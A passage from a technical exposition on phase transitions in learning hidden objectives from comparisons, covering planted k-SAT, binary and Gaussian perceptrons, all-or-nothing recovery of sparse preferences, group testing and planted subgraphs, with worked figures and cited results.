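The expected share of free variables follows from a short calculation. A random clause contains a given variable with probability k/n. Only one of the clause's 2^k − 1 possible patterns makes that variable's literal the only true one. Among αn clauses, the expected number that the variable supports is therefore

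αn · (k/n) · 1/(2^k − 1) = kα/(2^k − 1).

For large n this number has a Poisson distribution, so the chance that it is zero is

exp(−kα/(2^k − 1)).

For k = 3, this gives 65% free variables at density 1, 16% at density 4.267 and 1.4% at density 10. The percentage declines smoothly through the k-SAT threshold.

Longer clauses behave differently. The table takes each k at its predicted satisfiability threshold.

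| k | Chance that a literal is true | Variables that simple counting gets right | Free variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.1% | 69% | 16% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 63% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 50.4% | 58% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 50.05% | 53% | 0.1% |

At the threshold density for k = 10, direct hints about single variables still provide almost no information, yet hardly any variable is free. A nearly abrupt change is therefore possible, unlike in 3-SAT.

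### When is the hidden solution the only one?

The hidden assignment isn't the only solution if any variable is free, meaning that it can be flipped without violating a clause. In planted 3-SAT with n variables and α clauses per variable, the expected number of free variables is n · exp(−3α/7), which falls below one when the number of clauses passes (7/3) · n · ln n. For n = 1,000 that is about 16,000 clauses, nearly four times as many as it takes to make an ordinary random formula unsatisfiable.

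Roughly (7/3) · n · ln n clauses are also enough to make the hidden assignment the only solution. An assignment that differs from the hidden one on a share δ of the variables satisfies a random clause with probability 1 − (1 − (1 − δ)³)/7. Summing over all the other assignments shows that, with any fixed percentage more clauses than this, the expected number of other solutions tends to zero. Uniqueness therefore does have a sharp threshold, but it is of the same kind as the one for connectedness in a random graph, which typically becomes connected when its last isolated point gains an edge. Just before the uniqueness threshold, the remaining candidates differ from the hidden assignment in only a few variables.

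Other constraints leave no variable free. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2009), in *Quiet planting in the locked constraint satisfaction problems*, call a constraint *locked* if, once it is satisfied, changing any one of its variables violates it. Parity constraints are locked, and so is "exactly one of garden, lift and view". If every variable also belongs to at least two constraints, changing one variable forces others to change, and in the random problems they study, reaching another solution takes a number of changes proportional to n.

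Zdeborová and Krzakala predict that the threshold carries over in full for locked problems in which planting is quiet. They expect a planted instance to keep exponentially many solutions up to the satisfiability threshold, the density at which random constraints become contradictory. Beyond that density, truthful constraints should leave only one solution, or a pair if the problem has a mirror symmetry. They proved part of this for constraints that require exactly R of K variables to be yes, with every variable in the same number of constraints.

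Not-all-equal clauses fall in between. They hide the values of individual variables well enough that learning starts at a definite density, but learning is never complete at any fixed density because some variables stay free.

### The number of solutions is predictable

Abbe and Edwards proved that the logarithm of the number of solutions of planted k-SAT, divided by the number of variables n, approaches a fixed value as n grows. Their proof covers every k of at least 2 and every density outside a countable set of possible exceptions, and they don't know whether any of those exceptions exist. Abbe and Montanari had earlier shown this convergence only for an average over the clauses' patterns of negation.

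They also proved that, for any fixed φ between 0 and 1, having fewer than 2^(φn) solutions is a property with a sharp threshold. These thresholds can be sharp even if the logarithm of the number of solutions declines steadily. If it fell in a straight line as density increased, with only small random variation, large formulas would drop below 2^(0.6n) solutions at one predictable density and below 2^(0.3n) at another. In planted k-SAT, the logarithm stays proportional to n at every fixed density because some variables appear in no clause.

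Abbe and Edwards also study a model closer to a questionnaire, in which someone applies one fixed yes-or-no rule, such as "do you like most of these three features?", to many small random sets of variables and reports the answers. They extended the sharp-threshold result to a class of such rules, though in general the location of the threshold may shift with n.

### From clauses to comparisons

Suppose the tenant likes or dislikes each feature with equal strength, and has to choose between two flats that differ in three features. Flat A has a garden, while flat B has a lift and a view. The tenant chooses A if at least two of three statements are true: the tenant likes gardens, dislikes lifts, dislikes views. Four of the eight possible combinations agree with that choice, and each statement is true in three of those four. One answer therefore raises the probability of each statement from 50%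 to 75%, whereas a 3-clause raises it only to 57%. The probability after one answer is lower when the flats differ in more features, at 59% for 21 features and 54% for 101, but it stays above 50%.

In this respect comparisons resemble planted 3-SAT far more than parity questions, and they also leave features free in the same way. Changing one taste reverses the choice only if that taste was decisive, which happens with probability 1/2 when the flats differ in three features. After αn random comparisons of this kind, the expected share of free features is exp(−3α/2). Ruling out free features therefore takes about (2/3) · n · ln n comparisons, or about 4,600 for 1,000 features.

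The factor ln n arises because each question involves only a few features, so some features don't affect an answer until many questions have been asked. Real options often differ in many features at once. In *Decoding from Pooled Data* (El Alaoui, Ramdas and colleagues, 2016), every question involves a fixed share of all the variables, and the answer is a count. For example, a learner might ask how many of 500 features, chosen at random from 1,000, the tenant likes. If the tenant likes half of the 1,000, the paper's bounds imply that the answers first single out one set of likes after between n/log₂ n and twice that many questions, or roughly 100 to 200. So few questions can be enough because a count can supply several bits. A comparison supplies at most one, so a learner would need about 1,000 comparisons even if none were redundant. Still, the result shows that overlapping features can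 change how the amount of data needed grows with n, which a constant such as 4.267 clauses per variable cannot capture.

The analogy is even weaker for real-valued weights. The free-variable calculation works because a taste can only switch between like and dislike, and that switch is large enough to reverse some answers. A weight such as the commuter's value of a minute can normally still take a range of values however much feedback is collected, so it always counts as free under the k-SAT definition. The useful quantity is the width of that range.

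Finally, all these thresholds assume the questions are random. If every flat on the market has a lift, no number of comparisons between them can show whether the tenant cares about lifts, so both possibilities stay in the consistent set at any density. But asking about each feature in turn settles them all at a steady rate, as it did with the 20 hidden values.

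## Are discrete objectives pinned down more abruptly than continuous ones?

The tenant's likes and dislikes are discrete, while the commuter's value of a minute is continuous. Comparing the two kinds of objective requires a model that holds everything else constant. Physicists who study learning have used such a model, the *teacher–student perceptron*, since the 1980s.

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" has to work out the weights from the labels. Learning a linear reward from error-free comparisons is the same problem, because each answer is the sign of w* · x, where w* is the true weights and x is the difference between the two options' features.

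The standard version has n weights, and each entry of x is drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero, so the two options differ in every feature. The sample ratio α is the number of answers divided by n. The learner knows how the weights are distributed and that the answers contain no errors.

The *overlap* R measures how close a candidate is to the truth. It is the cosine of the angle between the candidate's list of weights and the true list, so it is 1 for the truth and about 0 for an unrelated candidate. When every weight is +1 or −1, a candidate with overlap R has a fraction (1 + R)/2 of its weights correct.

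### A jump with switches, a smooth curve with dials

When each weight is +1 or −1, the smallest error any learner can achieve falls gradually until there are about 1.249 answers per weight, then drops to zero. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives this figure, and *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) puts the same transition at 1.245. If each of a person's tastes is represented by one such weight, pinning down 1,000 tastes would take about 1,250 comparisons.

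The equations of Barbier and colleagues also imply that, just before the transition, a typical surviving candidate has an overlap of about 0.70. It therefore has 85% of the weights right and predicts 75% of new answers correctly. A learner that lets all the surviving candidates vote gets 90% of the weights and 81% of new answers right. For 1,000 weights, the last 100 answers before the transition cut the number of candidates from roughly 10^17 to one. Over those 100 answers, a typical survivor improves only from 82% of the weights right to 85%, and the remaining 15% become correct all at once at the transition.

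With Gaussian weights, the error falls without a jump. At the ratio where the ±1 learner reaches zero error, the best possible learner of Gaussian weights still gets about 23% of new comparisons wrong. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) shows that this learner's error approaches 0.4417/α for large α, where α is the number of answers per weight, so halving the error takes twice as many answers. The error is about 4% after ten answers per weight and 0.4% after a hundred.

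For discrete objectives, Györgyi predicted a sudden transition to perfect learning in 1990, and Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby explained it in 1992 as a trade-off between how many candidates there are and how well they fit. *Phase transitions of neural networks* (Kinzel, 1997) describes the simplest version of their calculation, which assumes training so noisy that only a candidate's average error rate affects how likely the learner is to adopt it. Mediocre candidates far outnumber good ones, so the learner settles on one of them when data are scarce. It jumps to the correct candidate when the sample ratio, scaled by how strongly training penalises errors, reaches 1.69, though a learner already in the mediocre state can stay stuck there until 2.08.

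These early results relied on the replica method, a non-rigorous relative of the cavity method. Barbier and colleagues proved that its formulas are correct for a wide range of weight distributions and response rules, including those used here. They solved the formulas numerically to find 1.249 and did not formally bound the numerical error. Their theorem concerns *almost exact* recovery, in which the share of wrong weights tends to zero, so alone it would allow a few wrong weights to remain. A short counting argument rules that out and also explains why there is a jump.

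### Counting the rivals

A candidate at an angle θ from the truth disagrees with it about a random comparison with probability θ/π, because a randomly oriented dividing line through the origin falls between two directions at angle θ that often. Since θ = arccos(R), the candidate matches one answer with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π and all αn answers with probability (1 − arccos(R)/π)^(αn).

The number of ±1 candidates with overlap R grows like e^(nH((1+R)/2)), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy in nats. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of rivals at overlap R that survive, and its exponential rate is

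H((1 + R)/2) + α · ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

The entropy term is positive and measures how many rivals there are at a given overlap. The other term is negative and grows in magnitude with the amount of data. When their sum is below zero, the expected number of surviving rivals at that overlap shrinks exponentially as n grows.

| Share of weights on which a rival differs | Chance that it matches one answer | Answers per weight at which the expected number of such rivals falls below one |
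|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 93.6% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 85.6% | 1.28 |
| 10% | 79.5% | 1.42 |
| 15% | 74.7% | 1.448 |
| 25% | 66.7% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 1.00 |

The data first eliminate the rivals closest to the true objective because there are so few of them, even though each matches almost every answer. Rivals that differ from the true objective on about 15% of the weights take the most data to eliminate, and by this count the last of them are gone once α exceeds 1.448.

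With 1,000 weights and 1,000 answers, for example, there are 2.6 × 10^23 candidates that differ from the truth on exactly ten weights. Each has a 2.4 × 10^−29 chance of matching all the answers, so the expected number of survivors is about 6 × 10^−6. Among candidates that differ on 100 weights, the expected number is about 10^40. The answers therefore rule out the candidates near the truth while a huge number farther away still match.

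The gap exists at every positive α. For a rival that differs on a small share δ of the weights, the entropy is about δ ln(1/δ) + δ, while the penalty is about (2α/π)√δ. As δ shrinks, the penalty becomes much larger than the entropy. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) makes the same comparison by plotting entropy and penalty against the error rate. For ±1 weights, there is a critical α beyond which the two curves meet only at zero error. With continuous weights, the meeting point moves smoothly towards zero as α grows.

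Gong and Li (2026) explain the square root in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. The sum w* · x is typically of size √n, and reversing one weight changes it by an amount of order one. This reverses only the answers that were nearly tied, about one in √n. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 answers, reversing a single weight contradicts 20 answers on average. In planted 3-SAT, the corresponding number does not grow with n, which is why some variables stay free.

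Gong and Li prove that nearly all solutions are isolated in this way at every positive density, even when the answers are random. *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2024) finds the same for the hidden solution of a related model, in which a candidate passes or fails depending on the size of a sum. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that below the transition other typical solutions are isolated too, and the data do not distinguish the teacher from them, so isolation does not help a learner recognise the teacher.

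The gap between the truth and its nearest rival turns almost exact recovery into exact recovery. If the learner picks a surviving candidate at random, then by the theorem, above 1.249 answers per weight, its overlap with the truth is very close to one. No rival lies that close, so with probability tending to one the candidate is the truth itself. That probability could be at most one half if two or more candidates survived, so with high probability only one is left. The best efficient method that Barbier and colleagues know of for finding it needs 1.493 answers per weight.

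### Why the true threshold is below 1.448

The count puts the transition at 1.448 instead of its true value of 1.249 because, as in random 3-SAT, the average is misleading. Here, rare sets of questions that leave enormous numbers of surviving objectives dominate the average.

Some of the excess comes from rare question sets with far more easy comparisons than usual. A comparison is easy when the true difference between the two options is large. Most candidates near the truth then imply the same answer, so the answer eliminates few of them. Counting only question sets with the normal mix of easy and hard comparisons lowers the bound from 1.448 to about 1.37. The rest of the excess comes from other rare coincidences among the questions.

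The transition also cannot come before one answer per weight, because the learner needs n bits and each answer supplies at most one. At 1.249 answers per weight, each answer has supplied 0.8 bits on average, so these comparisons are only a little less efficient than independent parity questions.

### The same count with continuous weights

Scale does not matter when the answer is a sign, so for continuous weights only the direction counts. The share of all directions that lie at an angle near θ from the truth has the exponential rate ln(sin θ). The data impose the same penalty as before, so the expected share of directions that lie near θ and survive has the rate

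ln(sin θ) + α · ln(1 − θ/π).

For large α, this is highest at an angle θ of about π/α. Most survivors are therefore near that angle, and since a candidate's error is θ/π, the count predicts an error of about 1/α. As α grows, most survivors get steadily closer to the true objective, whereas with ±1 weights they stay at a distance from it until they are eliminated.

The constant is too high because this is again an average over question sets. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a candidate picked at random from the consistent set actually has an error of about 0.625/α. The best possible learner, which in effect takes a vote, has the error of 0.4417/α given above.

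Continuous weights allow rivals at every angle from the truth, so no gap can open around it. A rival at angle θ contradicts on average αnθ/π of the αn answers, so one much closer than π/(αn) probably contradicts none. With ±1 weights, the smallest possible change is reversing one weight, which turns the direction by about 2/√n. For 1,000 weights and 1,000 answers, that is 0.063 radians, whereas rivals only start to fit every answer at around 0.003. The discrete learner has an advantage because it has no rivals at angles too small for the answers to rule them out.

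The same contrast appears in the information each weight holds. A ±1 weight holds only one bit, so the learner can finish learning it, while a continuous weight holds unlimited detail. When α is large, each doubling of the number of answers halves the angle and so adds about one bit per weight. Gaining that bit takes 10 more answers per weight if the learner already has 10, and 100 more if it already has 100.

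How fast the error falls also depends on the method. Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression, the usual way to fit the Bradley–Terry model, came within about 0.00001 of the best possible error when they tuned its regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The max-margin method, which picks the weights that satisfy all the answers by the widest margin, has an error of about 0.500/α, where α is the number of answers per weight. Ridge regression, which treats the answers as numbers and minimises squared error, has an error of about 0.2405/√α. To reach 1% error, the best possible learner needs about 44 answers per weight, max-margin 50 and ridge regression nearly 580. Simulations with 1,000 features matched the predictions closely. A slow fall in error can therefore reflect a poor method, but no method makes the error drop suddenly here.

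Uezu, in *On the conditions for the existence of Perfect Learning and power law*, reports a similar division across many kinds of network. The networks' errors follow power laws when the weights are continuous. With discrete weights, perfect learning is possible at a finite sample ratio if the answers are error-free and the student can represent the teacher's rule.

### Continuous objectives can jump too

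The change can be abrupt even with continuous weights. Benatti and colleagues used continuous weights of fixed total length and changed the rule that turns them into answers. Let h be the weighted sum w* · x divided by √n, which is typically of size one. The answer is the sign of sin(λh) instead of the sign of h, where λ is a fixed frequency, so it flips every time h passes a multiple of π/λ. Someone following this rule prefers A when it is slightly better than B, B when A is considerably better, and A again when the difference is larger still.

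Learning is smooth at low frequencies, but the overlap jumps when the frequency exceeds 1.944, a value at which about one answer in ten is the reverse of the ordinary perceptron's. At a frequency of 3, the learner has learned almost nothing just before 3.21 answers per weight, with a typical overlap of 0.006. The overlap then jumps to 0.968, and the error falls from 50% to 19%.

The paper describes a quantum perceptron, but it notes that an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit and that the effect comes entirely from the periodic rule. The result relies on the replica method and has not yet been proved for this rule and these inputs.

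The jump arises because the evidence each answer gives about individual weights almost cancels out. Under the ordinary rule, an answer of "A" makes it more likely that the person values the features in which A is ahead. Under the periodic rule, large differences give evidence in the wrong direction, which offsets the evidence from small ones. At a frequency of 3, the overlap grows about 350 times more slowly per early answer than under the ordinary rule. Each answer still carries nearly a full bit of information, but about combinations of weights, as with the parity questions and the quietly planted problems. A candidate's agreement with the answers is noticeable only when the candidate is close to the truth.

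The number of answers needed depends on how precise the candidate's weights must be to predict which band each h falls in, and narrower bands require more precision. Each weight needs about log₂ λ bits, so the sample ratio at the jump grows only logarithmically with the frequency λ.

Because the weights are still continuous after the jump, the error keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. For a randomly chosen survivor, it approaches 0.625/α, as it does for the ordinary perceptron. The response rule can therefore make learning start abruptly, while discreteness makes it end abruptly, and a problem can have an abrupt start or an abrupt end without the other.

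| Weights | Rule for the answer | Beginning of learning | End of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Sign of the difference | Gradual | None; best error about 0.44/α |
| +1 or −1 | Sign of the difference | Gradual | Jump to exact recovery at 1.249 |
| Continuous, fixed length | Periodic, frequency 3 | Almost nothing until a jump at 3.21 | None; random survivor's error about 0.625/α |
| +1 or −1 | Whether the difference is large or small | Nothing until 1 | Jump to recovery at 1 |

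The last row is an example that Barbier and colleagues call the symmetric door. Each answer shows only whether the size of the difference exceeds a cutoff, set so that "large" and "small" are equally common. The best possible predictions go from no better than chance to perfect at exactly one answer per weight, the earliest point the information limit allows. The answers then determine the weights up to a reversal of all their signs, which would leave every answer unchanged.

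*Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* (2018) describes another such start in parity machines, where several perceptrons each compute a sign and the output is the product of the signs. With at least three perceptrons, the overlap stays at zero while data are scarce and then jumps to a positive value.

Ordinary comparisons give little reason to expect such a late start. The periodic rule needs reversals in the total score, but a person who likes a slightly larger flat and dislikes a much larger one may show only a single reversal along one feature. If people usually choose the option with the higher total, each answer gives a direct hint about the weights and learning starts at once.

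### Are real objectives switches or dials?

Some objectives have parts that are naturally yes or no, such as whether an assistant may share a document or whether a tenant will accept a ground-floor flat. Others are trade-offs, such as speed against risk in driving, and the linear rewards in most of the theory have real-valued weights. The 1/α curve is the better guide for these continuous objectives.

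For the error to fall abruptly to zero, the learner must also know that every weight is +1 or −1. If the tenant's weights are all +1 or −1 but the learner allows any real numbers, the error follows the smooth curve, because Gaussian questions favour no direction and so make the tenant's weights no easier to find than any others of the same overall magnitude. At 1.249 answers per weight, a learner that knows about the restriction can be certain of every taste, while one that does not still gets about 23% of new comparisons wrong. The collapse therefore depends on both the data and the set of candidate weights, which the learner's designer chooses.

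Some objectives fall between on/off and continuous because their weights can take only a limited number of values. If each weight can take one of 100 equally spaced values, the same square-root argument still implies a gap around the true objective, so in theory learning still ends abruptly. But the spacing doesn't matter until the learner has narrowed each weight down to about a hundredth of its range. Under the 1/α law, this takes on the order of 100 answers per weight, and until then the learning curve looks continuous. As the number of levels increases, the final jump comes later and gets smaller.

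Real objectives may also combine a switch with a dial: whether a feature matters at all, and if so how much. Barbier and colleagues studied weights that are exactly zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. The error declined smoothly there, with no transition, because the sizes of the non-zero weights remain continuous. (Objectives in which only a tiny share of the features matter behave differently.)

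Even when every taste is a pure switch, the tastes are pinned down together at a fixed ratio of answers to tastes only if each comparison involves enough of them. Shorter comparisons leave some tastes undetermined. If the two flats in each comparison differ in K features, and K is fairly large, each taste decides about 0.8α√K answers on average, where α is the number of answers per taste. With 1,000 tastes and α = 1.25, K has to be about 50 before the expected number of undetermined tastes falls to one. People choosing between flats probably consider fewer features than that.

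Even when the objective is continuous, one answer can abruptly settle a single decision, such as whether the commuter should take a particular toll road. Which answer settles it depends on the toll. If the toll is close to the commuter's true indifference point, settling the decision can take very many answers, so the share of unsettled decisions over a range of tolls shrinks gradually.

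## Can many comparisons reveal almost nothing about a sparse objective?

Many objectives depend on only a few of the features a learner has to consider. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the example of a phone buyer who looks mainly at price, camera quality and interface design. Such an objective is *sparse*, meaning that only k of the N possible features have nonzero weight.

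Suppose the tenant cares about ten features, all equally, and the listings describe 10,000. If every feature had a weight of +1 or −1, determining the weights would take about 12,500 random comparisons. The sparse objective needs only about a hundred, because there are far fewer possible sparse objectives, but after most of those comparisons the learner may still have almost no information about which features matter.

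### The theorem

Niles-Weed and Zadik (2021), in *It was "all" for "nothing"*, proved this under the following assumptions:

- The number of relevant features, k, is a vanishing share of N as N grows.
- All k relevant weights are equal, and every set of k features is equally likely to be the true one.
- The two options differ in every feature, by independent Gaussian amounts.
- The answers contain no errors, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

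The critical number of answers is then k · log₂(N/k), and the jump in error there is called the *all-or-nothing transition*. If the learner has any fixed percentage fewer answers, the error of the best possible estimate approaches that of setting every weight to zero, while with any fixed percentage more, the error approaches zero.

For N = 10,000 and k = 10, the formula gives 10 · log₂(1,000), or about 100 answers. The theorem describes the limit of large N, and 10,000 is not especially large. There are 2.7 × 10^33 ways to choose ten features from 10,000, so the learner needs 111 bits. The formula is therefore about 10% too low, and the gap closes only slowly as N/k grows.

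The theorem also covers other ways of answering, as long as the answer depends only on the weighted difference between the options and is balanced between yes and no. For example, the critical number is the same if the tenant says only whether two flats are about equally good or very different.

### The last rivals have nothing in common with the truth

Counting the surviving rivals, as for ±1 weights, shows why there is no middle stage. Roughly (N/k)^(k(1−r)) rivals have a fraction r of the relevant features right, and each matches the result of any one ordinary comparison with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

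| Share of relevant features the rival has right | Chance that it matches one answer | Answers at which the expected number of such rivals falls below one, as a multiple of k · log₂(N/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.6% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 59.7% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 53.2% | 0.99 |
| 0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |

When every weight was +1 or −1, the rivals that lasted longest had 85% of the weights right, so a learner that picked any survivor already had much of the objective right. With a sparse objective, the rivals that last longest get none of the relevant features right. For large N, they also outnumber all the others until the critical point, so a randomly chosen survivor is almost certainly useless.

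The last few rows of the table are very close together, so the jump is less sharp in problems of moderate size. In the tenant's case, most of the learning happens in the last 50 of 130 answers. By the same kind of count, about 3 × 10^18 candidates survive the first 50 answers, and they get an average of only 0.2 features right out of ten. A typical survivor has roughly one feature right after 80 answers and one or two after 100. After 130 answers, the expected number of rivals is about 0.01, so the true objective is almost certainly the only candidate left.

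Ordinary comparisons still give hints about single features. A learner could keep a running total for each feature, adding the difference between the two flats when the preferred one has more of it and subtracting the difference otherwise. After 100 answers, the total for a relevant feature is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. About five of the ten relevant features will be above that level, but so will about 58 of the 9,990 irrelevant ones, by chance.

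### Why "all" forces "nothing"

The critical number is the entropy of the objective divided by the entropy of one answer. In the tenant's case, that is 111 bits divided by one bit.

An answer supplies a full bit only if the learner could not have predicted it. If the learner could already predict answers with 90% accuracy, each would supply at most 0.47 bits. Niles-Weed and Zadik express this as an identity:

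information gained from n answers = n · H(Y) − D.

Here H(Y) is the entropy of one answer, and D measures how far the answers are from coin flips independent of the questions. Each new answer increases D by the information that earlier answers gave about it.

Suppose a count like the one above shows that the learner knows the objective almost perfectly just after the critical number of answers, n*. The learner has then gained nearly all of the objective's entropy, which equals n* · H(Y). This is possible only if almost every answer supplied its full bit, so D must be negligible compared with n*.

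On average, answers also never become less predictable as data accumulate. If they became noticeably predictable well before n*, they would stay at least that predictable up to n*, and D would be too large. So at 90% of n*, the learner can still predict the next answer hardly better than chance.

A learner in this position can't know much about the objective. If its surviving candidates typically had 30% of the relevant features right, they would match 59.7% of new answers, and the answers would not look like coin flips. So if a learner knows the objective almost perfectly just above n*, it must have known almost nothing about it just below. As with the parity questions, each answer gives a full bit of information about the objective as a whole but hardly any about a single feature.

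This proof is practical because the "all" half is usually easy. It only requires showing that no rivals remain, whereas proving "nothing" directly requires ruling out every possible method of estimation.

### Ratings, deal-breakers and noisy answers

Gamarnik and Zadik (2017), in *High-Dimensional Regression with Binary Coefficients*, first observed the all-or-nothing transition in sparse linear regression. In this model the person rates each option with a number, which equals its true score plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Their result concerned one method, which picks the sparse objective that fits the ratings best. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, extended it to every method, with the critical number

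n* = 2k · ln(N/k) / ln(1 + k/σ²).

This is again a ratio of entropy to information, since one rating supplies at most ½ ln(1 + k/σ²) nats. With ten relevant features out of 10,000 and σ² = 1, it comes to about 58 ratings. The theorem requires k/σ² to exceed some constant, and its "nothing" half also requires k to be well below √N. Without noise, one rating would be enough, because almost surely only one set of ten features adds up to exactly that rating.

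Group testing is a closer match for deal-breakers. It is a way of finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples, where a pool tests positive if it includes at least one infected person. Similarly, a tenant might reject any flat that has at least one of k unacceptable features. If the learner shows flats with randomly chosen features, the critical number is

n* = k · ln(N/k) / h(q), with h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

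where q is the chance that a flat has no deal-breaker. Niles-Weed and Zadik proved this for every k that is a vanishing share of N and every q up to one half. At q = 1/2 the formula reduces to k · log₂(N/k), or about 100 flats for ten deal-breakers among 10,000 features. If the tenant would accept only a quarter of the flats, it gives about 123. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett's survey *Group Testing* (2019) reports the same transition at q = 1/2 for a more regular design, in which every item takes part in the same number of tests.

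The lack of early progress comes from the random design. *On the All-Or-Nothing Behavior of Bernoulli Group Testing* (Truong, Aldridge and Scarlett, 2020) contrasts this design with an adaptive method that finds the items one at a time, using about log₂(N/k) tests for each. The adaptive method needs about as many tests in total, but stopping halfway still gives half the items, whereas the same number of random tests would reveal almost none.

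If some yes-or-no answers are mistaken, the transition still occurs but takes more questions. *Information theoretic limits of learning a sparse rule* (Luneau, Macris and Barbier, 2020) derives the threshold k · log₂(N/k)/I, where I is the information in bits that one answer gives about the difference in score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer carries about 0.14 bits if the typical reward difference is one, and 0.48 bits if it is three. The tenant would then need to answer about 740 or 210 questions, respectively, instead of 100. These figures are extrapolations, because the proof requires k to grow faster than N^(8/9).

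### Unequal weights turn the jump into steps

Luneau and colleagues also allowed the relevant weights to take several sizes. The error then falls in steps, with the largest weights recovered first. If half of the relevant weights are three times as large as the other half, and the answers contain no errors, their formula predicts that the large weights are recovered at 0.74 times k · log₂(N/k) and the small ones at 1.53 times. If the large weights are twice the size of the small ones, the steps come at 0.93 and 1.08, and for weights closer in size they merge into a single jump.

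Takeuchi (2026), in *Direct and Converse Theorems in Estimating Signals with Sublinear Sparsity*, found a similar gap in a simpler problem, where the learner sees each weight directly but with noise. Recovery is almost perfect when the noise is below a level set by the smallest non-zero weight, and the data are useless when it is above a level set by the largest. The two levels coincide when all the non-zero weights have the same size. Otherwise, the theorems don't cover the noise levels in between.

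If the weights can take any real value, the error again has no final drop to zero. For noisy comparisons, including those that follow the Bradley–Terry model, Yao and colleagues proved that the best achievable squared error, measured on the compared pairs, is proportional to k · ln(N/k)/n after n comparisons. Without sparsity, it is proportional to N/n. For the tenant, k · ln(N/k) is 69 and N is 10,000, so sparsity greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, though halving the squared error still takes twice as many.

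### When do other hidden structures show a jump?

Since 2023, several papers have studied the same question for hidden groups in networks. Suppose that any two of n people know each other with probability p, except that the members of a hidden club all know one another. An observer sees who knows whom and has to find the club. When p = 1/2, an all-or-nothing transition occurs at a club size of 2 · log₂ n, which is about 20 members among 1,000 people.

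Mossel, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2023), in *Sharp Thresholds in Inference of Planted Subgraphs*, replaced the club with an arbitrary pattern of links. They proved that, for sufficiently dense patterns, the transition is all-or-nothing exactly when the pattern is (almost) balanced, meaning that no part has more links per person than the whole. Lee, Pernice and colleagues (2025), in *The Fundamental Limits of Recovering Planted Subgraphs*, showed that as the number of chance links falls, the densest part of an unbalanced pattern becomes recoverable first, then the densest part of what remains, and so on. Dense parts play the same role as large weights in a sparse objective. *Recovery thresholds for hidden weighted sparse graphs* (2026) establishes all-or-nothing transitions for some networks whose links have random strengths.

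Sparse patterns can behave differently. *Phase Transitions in Planted k-Factor Recovery* (Gaudio, Sandon and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which everyone has a fixed number of hidden links. In the simplest version, each person has one secret partner and, on average, λ chance acquaintances. An observer can identify almost all the couples when λ is at most one, and above that the achievable accuracy declines gradually. By the paper's formula, a simple pruning procedure identifies 97% of the couples at λ = 1.1, 66% at λ = 1.5 and 12% at λ = 3.

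The decline is gradual because small swaps create rivals close to the truth. If Ann is paired with Bob and Cat with Dan, chance links between Ann and Cat and between Bob and Dan make it equally plausible that those are the real couples, and the other couples are unaffected. A sparse objective with equal weights also has close rivals, which swap one relevant feature for an irrelevant one, but random comparisons that involve every feature rule them out early.

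Niles-Weed and Zadik (2020), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Tensor PCA*, turned this idea into a general condition for signals observed with Gaussian noise. The transition is all-or-nothing if two randomly chosen candidates are sufficiently unlikely to resemble each other. Sparse objectives are a good example, because two random sets of ten features out of 10,000 share only 0.01 features on average.

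### What would a monitor see?

Few of the theorem's assumptions hold for human preferences. People make mistakes, and they care about some things much more than others. Yao and colleagues give good reasons to expect sparsity, but a preference for a better camera is normally a matter of degree. As feedback accumulates, estimates of a person's objective are therefore more likely to improve gradually or in a series of steps than in a single jump.

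Real options also differ in fewer features. If two flats differ in a random 1% of the 10,000 features, there is a 90% chance that they differ in none of the ten that matter to the tenant, and the answer is then uninformative. *The Price of Sparsity* (2025) derives a threshold for ratings that involve only some of the features. The threshold is proportional to k · ln(N/k)/ln(m), where m is the average number of relevant features in each rating, so it rises as m falls.

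Prior knowledge, by contrast, reduces the information a learner needs. If the learner knew that the tenant's ten features came from a list of 100 common ones, it would need 44 bits instead of 111.

Where a jump does occur, the usual measures of progress give little warning. In the tenant's case, a learner that picked a surviving candidate at random after 50 answers would fit all 50 but predict only about 51% of new answers correctly. Even the best possible prediction, which combines all the surviving candidates, would be right only about 55% of the time, and about 60% after 80 answers. The estimated weights would also be close to their starting values and wouldn't clearly separate the features that matter from those that don't.

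For much larger N, even these small signs are absent before the transition, so a monitor would have trouble telling whether there was anything to learn. In the rating model, Reeves and colleagues proved that when k is well below √N and there are fewer than n* ratings, no statistical test can distinguish a person with a sparse objective from one whose ratings are pure noise of the same overall size.

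## When does noisy feedback leave no objective that fits every answer?

If people never made mistakes, their true objective would fit all of their answers, however many they gave. But people do make mistakes, so the true objective contradicts some of their answers, and as answers accumulate, every other candidate comes to contradict some too. The set of objectives that fit every answer then becomes empty, as the solution set of a random k-SAT formula does when enough clauses are added.

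A reward *fits* an answer if it gives the chosen option the higher score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a badly fitting reward remains possible, so the learner still has candidates when no reward fits every answer. But having no such reward does affect which estimates the learner can compute.

### Coin-flip answers

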